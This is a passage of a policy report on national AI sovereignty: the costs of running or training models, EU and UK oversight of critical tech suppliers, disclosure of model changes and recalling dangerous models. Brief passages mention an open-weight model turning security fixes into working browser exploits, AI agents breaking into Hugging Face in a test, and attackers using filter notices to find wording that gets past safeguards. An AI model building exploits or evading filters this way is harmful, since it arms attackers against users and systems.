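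Choosing an open model can also replace dependence on one foreign country with dependence on another. The strongest open models in Epoch's May table came from Chinese companies, including Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek. OpenAI's open model, gpt-oss-120b, was almost 11 points behind Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. China could stop its companies from releasing newer open models. The ministry would also find it hard to rule out a political slant or a hidden flaw in the copy it already has.

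American policy could restrict these models too. Woodward and Rogoyski describe reports in July that the United States was considering limits on access to Chinese open models. A group of 179 founders and companies opposed the limits. If a ministry's fallback was Kimi run through an American hosting company, the US government could then cut off both its main model and its fallback. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend storing the parameters locally and owning enough machines to run them.

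### What a country can buy

Woodward and Rogoyski separate the ability to run models from the ability to train them. They think most countries can afford to run good models under their own control, but only the United States and China can expect to train frontier ones. Their rough cost estimates explain why:

| Capability | Likely cost | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Running open or licensed models on domestic machines | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Loss of access to a foreign model |
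| Legal control over data and power to audit models | Modest | Foreign companies seeing sensitive data |
| Adapting an open model to a national language | Less than $10 million per model | Needs that the market neglects |
| Testing models and training specialists | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Inability to judge or use a model |
| Training a frontier model | Over $1 billion for one training run by 2027 | Dependence on foreign developers |

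The cost of the final training run for a frontier model has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. A country that spends $1 billion to catch up would have to spend several times as much soon afterwards to stay level. However, the computing needed to reach a given level of ability halves about every eight months, a 22-fold fall in three years, so a determined government can always build something like an old frontier model.

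Under the rest of the strategy, governments would share computing centres with their neighbours, negotiate guarantees of access, train specialists and maintain basic computer security. Woodward and Rogoyski think that for a country with little money, a pound spent on protecting essential systems almost certainly buys more security today than one spent on training a model.

*The Rise of Sovereign AI*, from the Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington, counts 184 government-backed projects up to June 2026 that are meant to make countries more self-reliant in AI. Of these, 59% involve infrastructure such as data centres. The United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the disclosed money, although the totals mix announced plans with actual spending.

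More than three-fifths of these projects disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those have an American one. Abu Dhabi's $3.54 billion government cloud, for example, keeps sensitive data inside the emirate but uses more than 4,000 Nvidia chips and a cloud service from Oracle, an American company. CNAS concludes that such projects move a country's exposure from one part of the American supply chain to another. That can still be an improvement, because a ban on new chips takes months to hurt users, while a ban on a model takes hours.

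Britain has committed £2 billion to expanding its public computing twentyfold by 2030, and a separate hardware plan includes a £750 million supercomputer. Britain's current machine, Isambard-AI, draws about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the government doesn't claim that this spending will buy parity with the frontier. In South Africa, the University of Cape Town has about $4.2 million for a shared computing centre that aims to serve 100 users in its first year.

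A model well behind the frontier can be good enough for a particular job. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) describes how the Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, a model that Switzerland trained from scratch. The adapted version translates confidential documents better than one of Meta's Llama models. This suggests that a government should test a domestic model on the work it needs done before judging the model by its general ranking.

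### How financial regulators oversee suppliers

Banks already rely on a few technology companies, and regulators have begun to supervise those companies directly. Since January 2025, the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their contracts for computer services. The three European financial supervisors collect these registers to identify the most important suppliers, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025).

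Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First List Of Critical ICT Third-party Providers Under DORA* explains that EU financial supervisors decide whether a supplier is critical by considering how much the financial system relies on it, how easily firms could replace it and how much damage its failure could do. In November 2025 they designated 19 suppliers as critical, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. They can inspect these companies and demand plans to fix weaknesses. If a supplier persistently fails to comply, national authorities can order financial firms to stop using the service. Such an order would cause the interruption the law is meant to prevent, so authorities would probably hesitate to issue one.

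Under a similar British law, the Treasury designates suppliers as critical third parties, and the Bank of England and two other regulators oversee them. The Treasury named the first four in July 2026: Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System* notes that the oversight covers only services that matter to the whole financial sector, and that banks remain responsible for their own risks. Both laws cover only finance, so they don't protect the transport ministry.

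By early December 2026, neither the EU nor Britain had designated OpenAI, Anthropic or any other specialist AI company, but officials at a meeting in Paris expected this to change. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight under DORA, said AI companies were interested in joining and would probably meet the criteria, according to Portfolio's *Léptek a hatóságok a történelmi léptékű támadások után* (2026), a Hungarian report based on Reuters. Patricia Dunne of the Central Bank of Ireland thought it was only a matter of time before an AI company joined the list.

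For now, a bank that buys Claude through Amazon's cloud is using a designated supplier. Regulators can examine how reliably Amazon's cloud runs, but they have no direct authority over Anthropic if it changes or retires the model, though they can still put pressure on it through the bank. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* describes a July 2026 statement by the European supervisors on how financial firms should manage the risks of frontier AI. DORA already makes those firms negotiate rights to audit a supplier, end the contract and get their data back.

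It is too early to know how much this oversight helps. According to UA.News' *EU may extend financial oversight to AI companies*, a Google Cloud fault disrupted European financial firms for several hours in October 2026, and a Microsoft outage lasted 24 hours in November. The EU had designated both companies a year earlier, so designation doesn't prevent all outages, though it may make them rarer or shorter. Financial firms reported 3,383 major incidents for 2025, the first year of reporting under DORA, and that number will be a baseline for later years.

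Oversight also costs suppliers money, and they may raise prices to recover it. A small AI provider would find the inspections harder to afford than Google would. If banks treat designation as a sign that a supplier is safe, it might increase dependence on the largest companies.

### Notice and disclosure

Outside finance, customers mostly depend on their contracts for protection. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend clauses that require notice before a withdrawal and help with moving to another model, but only "where these can be obtained". A small firm can't negotiate with OpenAI as a bank can. A law could give everyone a minimum notice period, say 90 days before a provider retires a model. Anthropic already promises 60 days. The longer the period, the longer the provider has to keep chips running an old model that few people use.

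No contract with a provider could have prevented the June 2026 suspension, because Anthropic had to obey the American government. Only that government could have promised not to order it. Woodward and Rogoyski want dependent countries to negotiate government commitments together, including published criteria for restricting a model, consultation beforehand, exemptions for allies and compensation if a government breaks the agreement.

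Other countries might not trust these promises. The United States kept the ability to deny its GPS satellite signal in a crisis, and even its European allies built their own system, Galileo. Galileo and the Russian and Chinese alternatives to GPS together cost tens of billions of dollars. Assurances can also require concessions. The United Arab Emirates accepted limits on its technology cooperation with China in exchange for closer access to American AI.

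Disclosing changes in a model's behaviour would help with problems such as Fable 5's hidden limit. A provider could label every answer with the model version and whether a filter intervened, and publish a dated list of changes. The EU's AI Act already requires providers to keep documentation up to date for companies that build on their models, but this may not cover every adjustment to a filter.

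Such records are easy to produce, since providers need to know which model gave an answer anyway. Anthropic raised the main objection when defending its hidden limit: attackers can use the notices to find wording that gets past a filter. As a compromise, providers could tell the user only that the model had limited its help, and show an independent auditor exactly what triggered the filter.

### When a model needs to be recalled

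Guaranteed access and open weights protect users by making a model harder to take away, but they also make it harder to recall if it turns out to be dangerous. A provider can't delete the copies of an open model that thousands of people have downloaded, and users can remove the safeguards from their copies.

Software developers often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update. In October 2026, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, had turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each. Because the model's weights are public, Z.ai could do very little if it regretted publishing them.

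In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos argues that the industry shouldn't release dangerous capabilities openly, because attackers adapt faster than defenders. He says a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, which is faster than a hospital can.

Defenders of open weights reply that potential victims need good models too. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, during a test. Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can prevent millions more, but Papadatos calls that claim overstated. Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies argued in a joint statement that keeping the best models at a few firms also creates single points of failure that outsiders can't inspect. Many of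 the signatories have a commercial interest in open models because they sell chips or services to people who run them.

The lag between closed and open models matters to both arguments. If an open model can do in six months what a closed one does now, recalling the closed one keeps those capabilities from attackers for about six months. The recall achieves little unless security teams use that time to find and fix weaknesses, and it takes the closed model away from them too. Denis Beau of the Bank of France suggested in Paris that regulators set deadlines for installing security updates. That would reduce the danger from both open and closed models, though it can't help in the days before an update is available.

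Governments could avoid part of the conflict by guaranteeing access to a certain level of ability rather than to a particular model. A provider might promise to keep its previous model running whenever it withdraws the newest. Most users could then carry on working, and outsiders would have had several months to find the older model's dangers. Anthropic kept Opus 4.8 online when it withdrew Fable 5, so it would have met this condition even though no guarantee required it to. The few security teams that needed Mythos 5 would still have lost access to it.

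Even this promise would need an exception for emergencies, in case the older model proved dangerous too. A useful exception would specify who can declare an emergency, what evidence they must show and when the order expires. In June 2026, the government's letter gave Anthropic no details of the danger, so a customer with such a guarantee could not have told whether the exception applied.
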